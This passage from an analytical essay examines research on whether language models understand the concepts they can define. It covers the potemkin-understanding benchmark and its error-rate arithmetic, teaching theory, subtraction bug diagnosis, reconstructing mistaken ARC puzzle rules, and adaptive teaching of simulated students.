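- Generating: the model writes an instance that also meets some extra constraints.
- Editing: the model changes or completes an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

In one editing task, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of a poem's third line. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

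The reported failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right, so the team doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 mean "no better than chance". If a model knew some answers and tossed a coin for the rest, the doubled rate would be the share of questions on which it guessed. The models' actual error rate was about 27%. (The proceedings version prints an overall rate of 0.44 for classifying, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

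The next table gives undoubled error rates by subject, averaged over the seven models from the figures in the appendix.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% failure rate for generating game theory examples is probably due largely to the extra constraints. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Sometimes all the numbers also had to be different. A model or a person could know what Pareto-optimal means and still fail to construct such a table. For psychological biases, the models only had to write a passage that showed two biases and avoided a third, and they failed much less often.

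Classifying biases raises a different problem because the right answer is a matter of judgement. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 41% of these labels wrong but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answer follows from the payoffs. Some of its errors on the posts may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

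The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. A program checked the game theory edits, so their labels are more reliable.

### Requiring more correct answers first

One correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, even in a person. A teacher might not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a model had to define a concept and also answer k classification questions correctly. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Among models that did better than chance, the average share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 when k was 0 to 0.40 when k was 4, a gain they describe as modest.

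Requiring ten correct answers in a row is strict for a learner that makes occasional mistakes. A model that has the right concept but errs independently on 10% of questions will get all ten right only 35% of the time. A score of 0.40 corresponds to about 91% accuracy on each question, if all questions are equally hard. So a low score here doesn't mean the model has misunderstood most of the concepts.

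The rise from 0.19 to 0.40 also implies that accuracy differed between concepts or between models. If every model had made random errors at the same rate on every concept, passing four extra questions would not have predicted performance on the next ten. The extra questions helped identify the more accurate cases, but they were of the same kind as the earlier ones. Questions chosen to rule out particular misunderstandings might have worked better, but someone would first have to know what those misunderstandings were.

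### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might hold a wrong but consistent version of a concept, or it might use the concept inconsistently. To find out which, the team asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate prompt, each model judged whether its own examples were instances. The "incoherence" score is twice the share of examples where the model's judgement conflicted with what it had been asked to produce.

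The average score was 0.22, so models disagreed with themselves on 11% of examples. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than a coin toss. That could mean it has a muddled understanding of game theory, but a model that answered "no" for every example would score 1, because half of the examples were supposed to be instances of the concept.

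A second, more general test used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got a question right, it wrote five new questions about the same concept, answered them, and graded each answer in a separate prompt. To catch graders that approve of everything, the model also put a subtle error into each answer and graded the altered version, which it should reject. The team doubled the share of unexpected grades and got an average of 0.62, ranging from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

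Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the rate of potemkin understanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and they take either error as a sign of misunderstanding. The true rate could be higher because the test would miss any wrong answer that the model approves.

### Disagreement without a misconception

This reasoning assumes that a model with the right concept never makes mistakes. Suppose a model has the right concept but gets 10% of its answers wrong and misgrades 10% of answers, with all errors independent.

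| Answer | Grade | Probability | Disagrees with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | 0.81 | no |
| right | rejects | 0.09 | yes |
| wrong | rejects | 0.09 | yes |
| wrong | accepts | 0.01 | no |

The model disagrees with itself 18% of the time, and doubling turns this into 0.36, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. This model has no misconception at all. With an error rate of a for answers and g for grades, the rate of disagreement is

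a(1 − g) + g(1 − a).

If the model always succeeds in making an answer wrong, only the 10% of grading errors count in the half of the test that uses altered answers, and the combined score falls to 0.28. If it also fails to introduce an error 10% of the time, the score returns to 0.36. To reach the average of 0.62 by slips alone, a model would need error rates of 19% to 25% at each step. Those rates are high, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the models slipped that often or had other problems too.

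Self-disagreement is a poor measure of consistent misunderstanding. A model that has wrongly learned that haiku have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would write such poems and approve all of them, so it would score 0, while a model with the right concept can score 0.36.

Doubling also undermines the claim that 0.62 is a lower bound. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so the rate of disagreement can't exceed the share of cases that contain an error. In the example, the rate of disagreement is 18%, and 19% of cases contain an error. Doubling the rate gives 0.36, which is well above 19% and so isn't a lower bound on errors. For the nine models together, the argument supports only the undoubled figure, which means that the model made some mistake in answering, altering or grading in at least 31% of cases.

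The paper's example of the test contains a grading mistake. A model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, in which one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two were third cousins, then wrongly rejected that answer. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, including these two people, are third cousins.

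Grading errors can also come from a general tendency to say no. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions that lacked an important phrase or had some key words replaced. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other models recognised the false versions much better than the correct ones. Most of them looked for reasons to reject a definition and sometimes made one up. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway. (The printed prompt has a place for the definition but not for the term it defines. If the models didn't see the term, some of the rejections may have been reasonable.)

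A similar tendency could have affected the test with MMLU questions, because the grader's instructions were to accept only answers that were "completely correct", including the reasoning. A grader that rejected everything or accepted everything would score 1. The scores of 0.82 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL aren't far below 1, so those models may just have strongly favoured one verdict. Reporting the results for original and altered answers separately would show whether they did.

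But random slips don't explain everything. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 23.5% of the benchmark's examples. If it misjudged its own examples equally often and at random, it would contradict itself at least 23.5% of the time, but it did so only 2% of the time. Its own examples may have been unusually clear. It might also have made the same mistake in writing an example and in judging it, which would suggest a stable misunderstanding. An expert could tell these explanations apart by checking the examples. Researchers could also measure misapplication directly, as Telle and colleagues did for divisibility.

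### What people would do

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it may be failing the way students often do. The post also points out that the paper doesn't show how to prove that a set of questions is a keystone.

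This is a strong objection, because the keystone property depends on F_h, and Mancoridis and colleagues assumed what F_h contains instead of measuring it by giving people the same tasks. They anticipate the worry that people might fail these tasks too, and reply with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o states that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then suggests a third side that isn't between 5 and 9 for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Each example is convincing, but the team selected them for this purpose, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. A better test would measure how often people who had defined a concept correctly failed the same tasks.

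The post's author also objects that doubling makes the results look worse. That is fair for classifying, but the author also halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled. Both should stay at 40%, not 20%. The author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the stronger conclusion, describing models that define a rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it in ways that no person who knew the definition would. That is plausible when a model rhymes "out" with "soft", but it is unproven for the benchmark as a whole without a human comparison.

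In the rhyme example, GPT-4o gave the right definition and recognised its own mistake, so two of its three answers suggest that it had the right concept. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support or override one another, and this could explain the mixed answers. With people, we can usually assume that explaining and applying a concept draw on the same understanding, so success at one predicts success at the other. But a model may give a bad answer even when it has a sound procedure, because a competing one overrode it, and it may reach a good answer through several crude procedures.

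If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which single interpretation f a model has, because different tasks may bring out different ones. Queloz and Beckmann propose examining the model's mechanisms to see whether a sound one reliably controls the output. Someone who can only ask questions would therefore need to test a model's definition of a concept separately from its use of the concept.

The benchmark's models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work has also found that models make mistakes in applying knowledge even when they have it. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, includes sets of questions that need the same knowledge but require more and more application. None of the eight models did better at the most demanding level than at the middle level. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge in the prompt, accuracy at the middle level rose to between 83% and 100% for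 all but one of the models, while accuracy at the most demanding level was still between 63% and 94%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy at the most demanding level by another 3 to 15 points.

The same check would work for the definition test. If a model still made errors when given the correct definition, most would be errors in deduction, as with the altered arithmetic.

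### Teaching a learner whose class is unknown

A keystone set for people may fail with a model because nobody knows which misunderstandings the model can have. In teaching theory, Dasgupta and colleagues study the same problem with a teacher who knows only that the learner's hypothesis class is one of k candidates, all of which contain the target. If each candidate class has a teaching set of t examples, the teacher can combine the k sets and show at most t × k examples, and in some cases no smaller fixed set is enough.

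One of their constructions shows why. Each example consists of k numbers, called features, and the learner looks at only one of them. It picks a cutoff and labels an example positive if that feature is above it. The teacher doesn't know which feature the learner uses. With three features, the positive examples are as follows.

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
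| P1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | in |
| P2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | in |
| P3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | in |

There are also three negative examples, which are the same rows with minus signs. A cutoff of 0 is right for every feature. To teach it to a learner that uses feature 2, the teacher needs only P2 and its negative, because their values of 1 and −1 are the closest to 0. But suppose the teacher shows every example except P2. The learner has seen only 2 and 3 as positive values of feature 2, so it could choose a cutoff of 1.5 and wrongly reject P2. The same can happen with any other example the teacher leaves out, so a fixed set must contain all six. With 1,000 features it must contain all 2,000 examples, although two would be enough if the teacher knew which feature the learner used.

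An exam for this kind of learner has the same problem. Questions about P1 and its negative would expose every wrong cutoff on feature 1 but could miss a wrong cutoff on feature 2. To be safe, the examiner needs questions on every feature the learner might use.

A teacher who can see the learner's answers before choosing the next example avoids this growth. In this version, the learner always adopts a rule that fits every example shown so far, and the teacher can test that rule on any example. The learner with a cutoff of 1.5 on feature 2 gets P2 wrong, so the teacher shows P2. The teacher doesn't need to know which feature the learner uses, because it can choose an example the learner gets wrong. Each correction rules out at least the learner's current rule. A learner that uses one feature has at most seven different rules on these examples, so six corrections are always enough, even with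 1,000 features.

Correcting arbitrary mistakes one at a time could take far too long with a class of a million rules. Dasgupta and colleagues give a method for choosing which mistakes to correct. Every example starts with the same small weight and its own random threshold. After each answer from the learner, the teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of all the examples the learner gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. The teacher shows an example when its weight first passes its threshold, so examples the learner repeatedly gets wrong are the most likely to be shown.

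The method needs an upper limit N on the number of rules in the class, but not a list of them. If there are m possible examples and the smallest teaching set has t, the expected number of examples shown is at most

(1 + t log₂ 2m) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the method's limit on the number of rounds. With a million examples, a million rules, t = 2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 720 examples. In an experiment with 4,000 points arranged in two crescents, the method taught a standard classifier with only 19 of them, chosen in five batches.

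The teacher can also use fewer examples if the learner reports when it is undecided. The teacher goes through the examples in random order and labels one only when the concepts that still fit disagree about it. Suppose the target is "even" in the four-concept class from the first section and the order begins 3, 2, 8, 6. All four concepts exclude 3, so the teacher moves on. The learner is undecided about 2, so the teacher shows "2 in", which leaves "even" and "power of two". These agree on 8 but not on 6, so the teacher shows "6 in". The learner now has the right concept, and the teacher has found a smallest teaching set without knowing the class.

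Both methods reduce the number of examples the teacher must show, but not the number of questions it must ask. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who doesn't know the class has to either show or ask about every example, since the learner might otherwise be wrong about the one left out. The last row of the haiku table is such a case. Adaptive teaching can therefore correct a model efficiently once someone has found its mistakes, but it doesn't provide a short exam that finds them all.

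A weaker guarantee requires no assumption about the class. If a model answers 299 randomly drawn questions correctly, then with 95% confidence its error rate on questions from the same source is below 1%. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this kind of inference from benchmark scores, but they reject the further inference from success on exam questions to success on different tasks, which a keystone set would justify for people.

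Slips cause more trouble for adaptive teaching, because the theory assumes that the learner's concept always fits the examples it has seen. In the "wudsy" experiment, GPT-4 often stated rules that contradicted examples still in the prompt. A model that has the right concept but misjudges 10% of examples would also get about 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, so a teacher who waited for a perfect round would never stop. In their experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues stopped once the learner's accuracy was within one percentage point of what it achieved with all the data. A teacher could use a similar tolerance with a language model, but might then overlook a small, consistent misunderstanding among the slips.

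## Reconstructing a wrong rule from wrong answers

Different faulty rules usually produce different wrong answers, so a wrong answer can show which rule a learner followed. Open-ended questions work best because the answer to a subtraction problem, for example, can separate many candidate rules at once, while an answer of "in" or "out" splits them into only two groups. Researchers in the 1970s used this method to diagnose children's arithmetic mistakes. In 2026, another group applied it to mistakes that people and language models made on grid puzzles, using a language model to search for the faulty rules. They found a matching rule for about half of the mistakes, and often more than one.

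### Two subtraction faults with the same answer

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues described arithmetic as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in one column or borrowing from the next. Each procedure can have faulty versions, or *bugs*. Their program swaps in one or more bugs, works through the problems a child has done, and looks for a version that gives the child's answers. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn recalls that Brown and Burton's 1978 studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs in skills like subtraction.

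The table shows what three of these bugs do to four problems.

| Procedure | 58 − 17 | 52 − 17 | 61 − 15 | 185 − 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 41 | 35 | 46 | 172 |
| take the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 41 | 45 | 54 | 172 |
| borrow, but don't reduce the next digit | 41 | 45 | 56 | 172 |
| line the numbers up on the left | 41 | 35 | 46 | 55 |

The first problem is useless for diagnosis because all four procedures give the correct answer. A child who answers 45 to the second is making a mistake, but two bugs explain that answer equally well. Those two bugs give different answers to the third problem, so it shows which one the child has.

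Suppose the top digit t in the units column is smaller than the bottom digit b. A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger writes b − t, and a child who borrows without reducing the tens digit writes 10 + t − b. These are equal only when b − t = 5, as in 52 − 17. Five of the 45 digit pairs that require borrowing have this difference, so a teacher who picks problems at random will sometimes pick one where both bugs give the same answer.

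Brown and colleagues describe a boy, Max, who calculates 437 − 284 as 253. His teacher tells him that he forgot to reduce the 4 when he borrowed. Max doesn't understand, because he always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and has never borrowed. Both errors give 5 in the tens column, since 13 − 8 and 8 − 3 are both 5.

One well-chosen problem can separate all four procedures in the table. For 265 − 18, they give 247, 253, 257 and 85.

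Some pairs of bugs give the same answer to every problem. Suppose one child adds each column without carrying, then writes the number of carries at the front of the answer. Another child writes the carried 1 to the left of the next digit instead of adding it, so that the 3 in 38 becomes 13. Both get 174 for 38 + 46, and they will agree on every other addition problem too. Like the P3 programs `+-o` and `o`, the two procedures differ only in how they reach the answer. A teacher would have to watch the children work to find out which procedure to correct.

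### Stopping at the first rule that fits

To train teachers to diagnose errors, the team built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer plays a child whose arithmetic has a bug and the players set it problems. In one session, the computer began with 17 + 5 = 13. The players then asked for 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and the computer answered 15 and 23. The players concluded that the child adds the carried digit back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. This rule fits all three answers, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39. The computer answered 15, because the simulated child was adding up all the digits.

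The players had chosen problems much like the first one, and their rule and the true one agree on all of them. Brown and colleagues recommend always keeping at least two hypotheses in mind and choosing a problem on which they disagree. After about an hour and a half with the game, 24 student teachers correctly described 75 of 168 consistent faults in a written test, compared with 55 before. (No comparison group took both tests without playing, so practice may explain some of the improvement.)

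Children also make random slips, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence for a bug. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a child has a bug only if the bug reproduces all of the child's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. This requirement is strict because a random slip is unlikely to recur on every problem where a bug would show.

In their experience, nearly all systematic errors were small changes to the correct procedure, but they warn against reading much into this, because a flexible notation makes it easy to edit a correct procedure into almost any faulty one. A good theory should therefore produce the bugs that children have and none of the absurd ones that experts agree no child would have. In their theory, a child who has missed or forgotten part of the procedure reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking 1 from 0, and improvises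 a way around it. Such a theory gives someone making a diagnosis a prior over faulty rules.

Even so, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

### Editing a correct program until it makes the same mistake

Subtraction has few enough steps for researchers to list the likely bugs by hand. Each ARC grid puzzle has a different rule, so nobody could write such a list for hundreds of them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the bugs, working from one wrong answer at a time.

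1. Start from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A programmer had already written one for each of the 400 puzzles in ARC's training set, in a language with 160 operations on grids. For the 400 evaluation puzzles, a language model wrote most of the programs.
2. Show a language model the program, the puzzle and the wrong grid, and ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces that grid. It makes 15 proposals, five each with a limit of two, four and eight lines.
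3. Apply each proposal, delete any lines that no longer affect the output, and run the program on the test grid.
4. Keep the program if its output matches the wrong grid. For grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ, to allow for misclicks.

The language model only suggests edits, and the computer checks them, so a bad suggestion can make the method miss a rule but can't create a false match.

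In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured a different shape red. A program that picks the rightmost shape instead of the least common one reproduces this answer. This program gives the right output for the first two demonstrations but fails on the third, so someone could plausibly have arrived at the same rule.

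The human data came from an earlier collection of attempts at ARC puzzles. LeGris and colleagues removed 18% of the wrong attempts, which were blank, copied from another grid in the puzzle, or within two cells of the right answer. That left 7,402 attempts by 1,387 people. The method found at least one matching program for 49.1% of them, or 42.7% if every cell has to match. The matching programs had about three edited lines on average.

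For comparison, the team tried every possible change to a single line of the training programs, over 16 million changes. These accounted for 25.8% of the wrong attempts on the training puzzles, while the language model's proposals accounted for 52.5%. Trying every combination of two or three changes would take far too long.

Luck can't explain these matches. The exhaustive search ran about 23,500 working programs per puzzle, but a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways, so a person who filled in cells at random would almost never match a program's output. The mistakes therefore have structure, but so does the mistake of a person who finds the right rule and then overlooks one object. A program that leaves out that object will reproduce the mistake, so the method would report a faulty rule when the person had made a deductive error.

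### Shorter rules that fit few of the demonstrations

The reconstructed programs were usually shorter than the correct ones, but that alone isn't evidence that people simplify. The edits replace lines and never add any, so programs can't get longer. LeGris and colleagues measured this bias by running the same procedure with the correct grid in place of a wrong one. On the training puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for the control programs, a difference of 13.9 percentage points. On the evaluation puzzles, the difference was 21.5 points. The team concludes that people tend to oversimplify.

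The control may not remove the whole bias. A program that already gives the correct grid needs no real change, but a wrong grid always requires a change that affects the output. Such a change often disconnects other lines, so breaking a program might shorten it regardless of what the person was thinking. A closer comparison would use wrong grids produced by known faults that are no simpler than the correct rule. The method also can't find wrong rules that need more lines than the correct one.

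Because each reconstructed rule is a program, the team could also run it on the demonstrations the person had seen. Among the attempts with a matching program, an estimated 20.9% had a rule that fit some of the demonstrations but not all. Only 1.7% had a rule that fit all of them, which would make the person's answer as defensible as the official one. Of the rules that fit only some demonstrations, 36% fit just the first one or first few, and 16% fit just the last. People may have stopped checking once a rule had worked a few times. But puzzle designers may also put simple demonstrations first, so that a rule that ignores a later complication still fits the early ones.

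The remaining 77.4% had rules that failed on every demonstration. Someone is unlikely to settle on a rule that contradicts everything on the screen. In many of these cases, the person probably had a better rule and carried out only part of it, or the program matches the answer but isn't the rule the person used.

A language model also sorted the faults on the training puzzles into types. In the most common type, at 45.2%, someone used the wrong feature in an otherwise correct operation, such as picking the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. Another 11.9% left out part of the procedure, and 22.3% fit none of the types.

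### More reasoning, more coherent mistakes

LeGris and colleagues then applied the method to two openly available reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. Qwen3.5-27B is a smaller model from 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every training puzzle. In the table, "extra shortening" is the difference in percentage points from the control programs. The last two columns show shares of the mistakes that had a matching program.

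| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes with a matching program | Extra shortening | Fits some demonstrations | Fits all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 7.3% |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS made fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes looked more like the result of reasonable rules. At low effort, 16% of the reconstructed rules fit at least one demonstration, compared with 40% at high effort. We would expect this if the model used the extra reasoning to check candidate rules and discard those that failed.

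Part of the change could have come from the puzzles, because at low effort the model also fails on easy ones, where its mistakes may be of a different kind. The team compared the models on 56 puzzles where people and every model had made at least one mistake that matched a program. On these puzzles, extra shortening still fell from 29.3 points at low effort to 18.6 at high effort.

Missing answers are harder to rule out as a cause. At high effort, 411 of GPT-OSS's 1,153 wrong responses contained no usable grid, so the analysis excluded them. This often happens when the model has reached its output limit or stopped following the format. At low effort, only 60 of 3,119 wrong responses lacked a usable grid. If the excluded responses came from the puzzles that confused the model most, the remaining mistakes would make it look more coherent at high effort than it was.

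The shares in the last column are also surprisingly low. When o3 stated its rules for simpler grid puzzles, over half of its wrong grids came with a rule that fit every demonstration. The models and puzzles differ, but the method may also explain some of the gap, because editing a few lines of the correct program might not produce a coherent rule based on an entirely different idea.

Human and machine mistakes were similar but not the same. A classifier comparing one of each from the same puzzle, using only the changes to the programs, identified the machine's mistake 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did little better than guessing for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS at high effort. The programs for the models' mistakes contained added arithmetic more often than those for people's mistakes (10% to 16%, compared with about 5%). Receiving colours as digits may have encouraged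 this in the models, although the same operations also calculate sizes and positions.

### Several programs for one wrong grid

When the method found any program that reproduced a wrong grid, it typically found two different ones, and sometimes as many as twelve. In one puzzle, the correct program finds the least common colour. One edited version always uses green instead, and another does the same and also changes how the program selects part of the grid. Both reproduce the same person's answer.

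Both programs predict that answer exactly, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. The choice between them then depends entirely on which rule people are more likely to adopt in the first place. LeGris and colleagues don't yet weight the programs this way.

To measure how often the method recovers a known fault, they made 148 wrong grids by changing correct programs, almost always in a single line. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a matching program for all but one grid, but it recovered the exact program behind the grid only about two thirds of the time. In one case, the correct program expands single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour, but the faulty version left the centre cell unchanged. The fault could be a recolouring step that skips the centre or a missing step that should have filled the inside, and the team's classifier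 puts these into different types. It assigned the right type to 85% of the faults when given the true programs and to 76% when given the reconstructed ones.

These conditions favoured the method because every fault was a small edit in the method's own language. For real mistakes, nobody knows the true rule or whether it resembles any of the matching programs.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two programs give the same output for every possible grid, they express the same concept, and either one will predict what the learner does next. The rest, like the two explanations of 45, can be resolved by asking one more question. For the puzzle with the red shape, for example, the paper describes the mistake once as picking the rightmost shape and once as picking the one at the top right. A new grid with its rightmost shape at the bottom would show which rule a person had in mind.

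Each person in the data answered only one test grid per puzzle, so the team couldn't apply Brown and VanLehn's requirement that a bug reproduce a whole test. A follow-up study could choose a second grid on which the matching programs all disagree. People would have to answer it before learning that their first answer was wrong, because the feedback might change their rule. For a language model, both grids would have to be in the same prompt, because the kind of rule a model outputs for a puzzle often changes between runs.

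A second grid would also test whether any of the programs is right. If the person's next answer matches none of them, the person either slipped or was following some other rule. If it matches one, that is much stronger evidence for the program than the first match, because the search used the first answer, but not the second, to find it.

A program can predict every answer without describing how the learner works. LeGris and colleagues say their method identifies a rule someone may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. A model that copies and adjusts the most similar demonstration might give the same answers as one of these programs over a limited range of grids without representing any such rule.

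Half of the mistakes have no matching program, and these are the hardest to interpret. Some may come from rules that are more elaborate than the correct one, or that need more edits than the method allows. Others may be slips that affect more than two cells, or answers that follow no consistent rule. The lack of a matching program therefore can't be counted as evidence that a person or model answered without a rule.

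### Inferring a misconception while teaching

A teacher can start correcting a student before finishing the diagnosis. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) studies teachers who do both at once. The student starts with one of several misconceptions, and the teacher doesn't know which. The teacher poses a problem, the student guesses, and the teacher reveals the correct answer before choosing the next problem.

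In one task, the students learn to add and multiply fractions. One type of student treats multiplication like addition and keeps the common denominator, so 1/5 × 2/5 becomes 2/5. The other type treats addition like multiplication and adds the numerators and denominators separately, so 1/2 + 1/4 becomes 2/6. Each type does the other operation correctly. The first type needs to see multiplications, especially with equal denominators, and the second needs to see additions with different denominators.

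Ross and Andreas simulated the students as Bayesian learners whose misconceptions were part of their priors. Their teaching program, ATOM, repeats two steps. It first picks the student type α that makes all the guesses so far most probable, which is the α with the highest value of

Σ log P(guess | problem, earlier examples, α).

It then picks the example that would most raise that student's belief in the correct concept. The sum accounts for what the student had seen before each guess, because a student who has just been corrected may no longer make the original mistake.

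A second task shows why the student's type matters. Students learn a function that is undefined for some numbers and equals ax + b for the rest. Suppose the true condition is "greater than 2" and a student believes it is "greater than 4". Among whole numbers, only 3 and 4 reveal the difference. A teacher who has identified the misconception will show one of them immediately, but a teacher who thinks the student is wrong about b may spend a long time on other numbers. A third task covers the past tense of English verbs, with students who are unfamiliar with one of four endings.

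ATOM taught the simulated students almost as quickly as a program that knew their type from the start, and faster than one that guessed the type at the beginning and never revised it. A 2023 version of GPT-4, given a description of the possible types, taught the students better than random examples did but worse than all three programs. When Ross and Andreas asked it afterwards which type of student it had taught, it was right every time for verbs, 67% of the time for fractions and 53% for functions. Fractions and functions each had only two types, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

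GPT-4's guesses about the students learning a function became less accurate as the lesson went on, falling from 64% after ten examples to 53% after forty. By then the students had usually learned the function and were answering correctly. Their early mistakes were still in the conversation, but GPT-4 seems to have relied on the recent answers. The students learning verbs, by contrast, were still making mistakes at the end of the lesson.

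Ross and Andreas also ran the function task with people, after giving each of them a misleading hint to create the misconception. Participants had ten minutes and could submit guesses at any time, with higher scores for early, accurate guesses. They averaged 0.21 with random examples and between 0.27 and 0.28 when ATOM or GPT-4 chose the examples. ATOM identified the participant's misconception 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, barely better than chance, yet participants scored about the same with either teacher.

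GPT-4 may have made up for its poor diagnosis by choosing easier examples. It tended to start with small numbers, which make it easier for people to work out a and b, while ATOM started with large ones because they rule out more functions. A student's progress is therefore poor evidence that the teacher has understood the mistake. In adaptive teaching theory, too, a teacher can correct a learner's errors one after another without identifying the rule behind them.

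ATOM's diagnoses also depended on a short list of possible misconceptions, and in the simulations this list always included the student's own. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but the programs that LeGris and colleagues reconstruct could provide a first version for a particular puzzle. A teacher could then choose the next example as ATOM does. If the list omits the true misconception, ATOM's first step will still select the best of the wrong candidates, so the teacher would also need to check whether that candidate predicts the learner's next answers.
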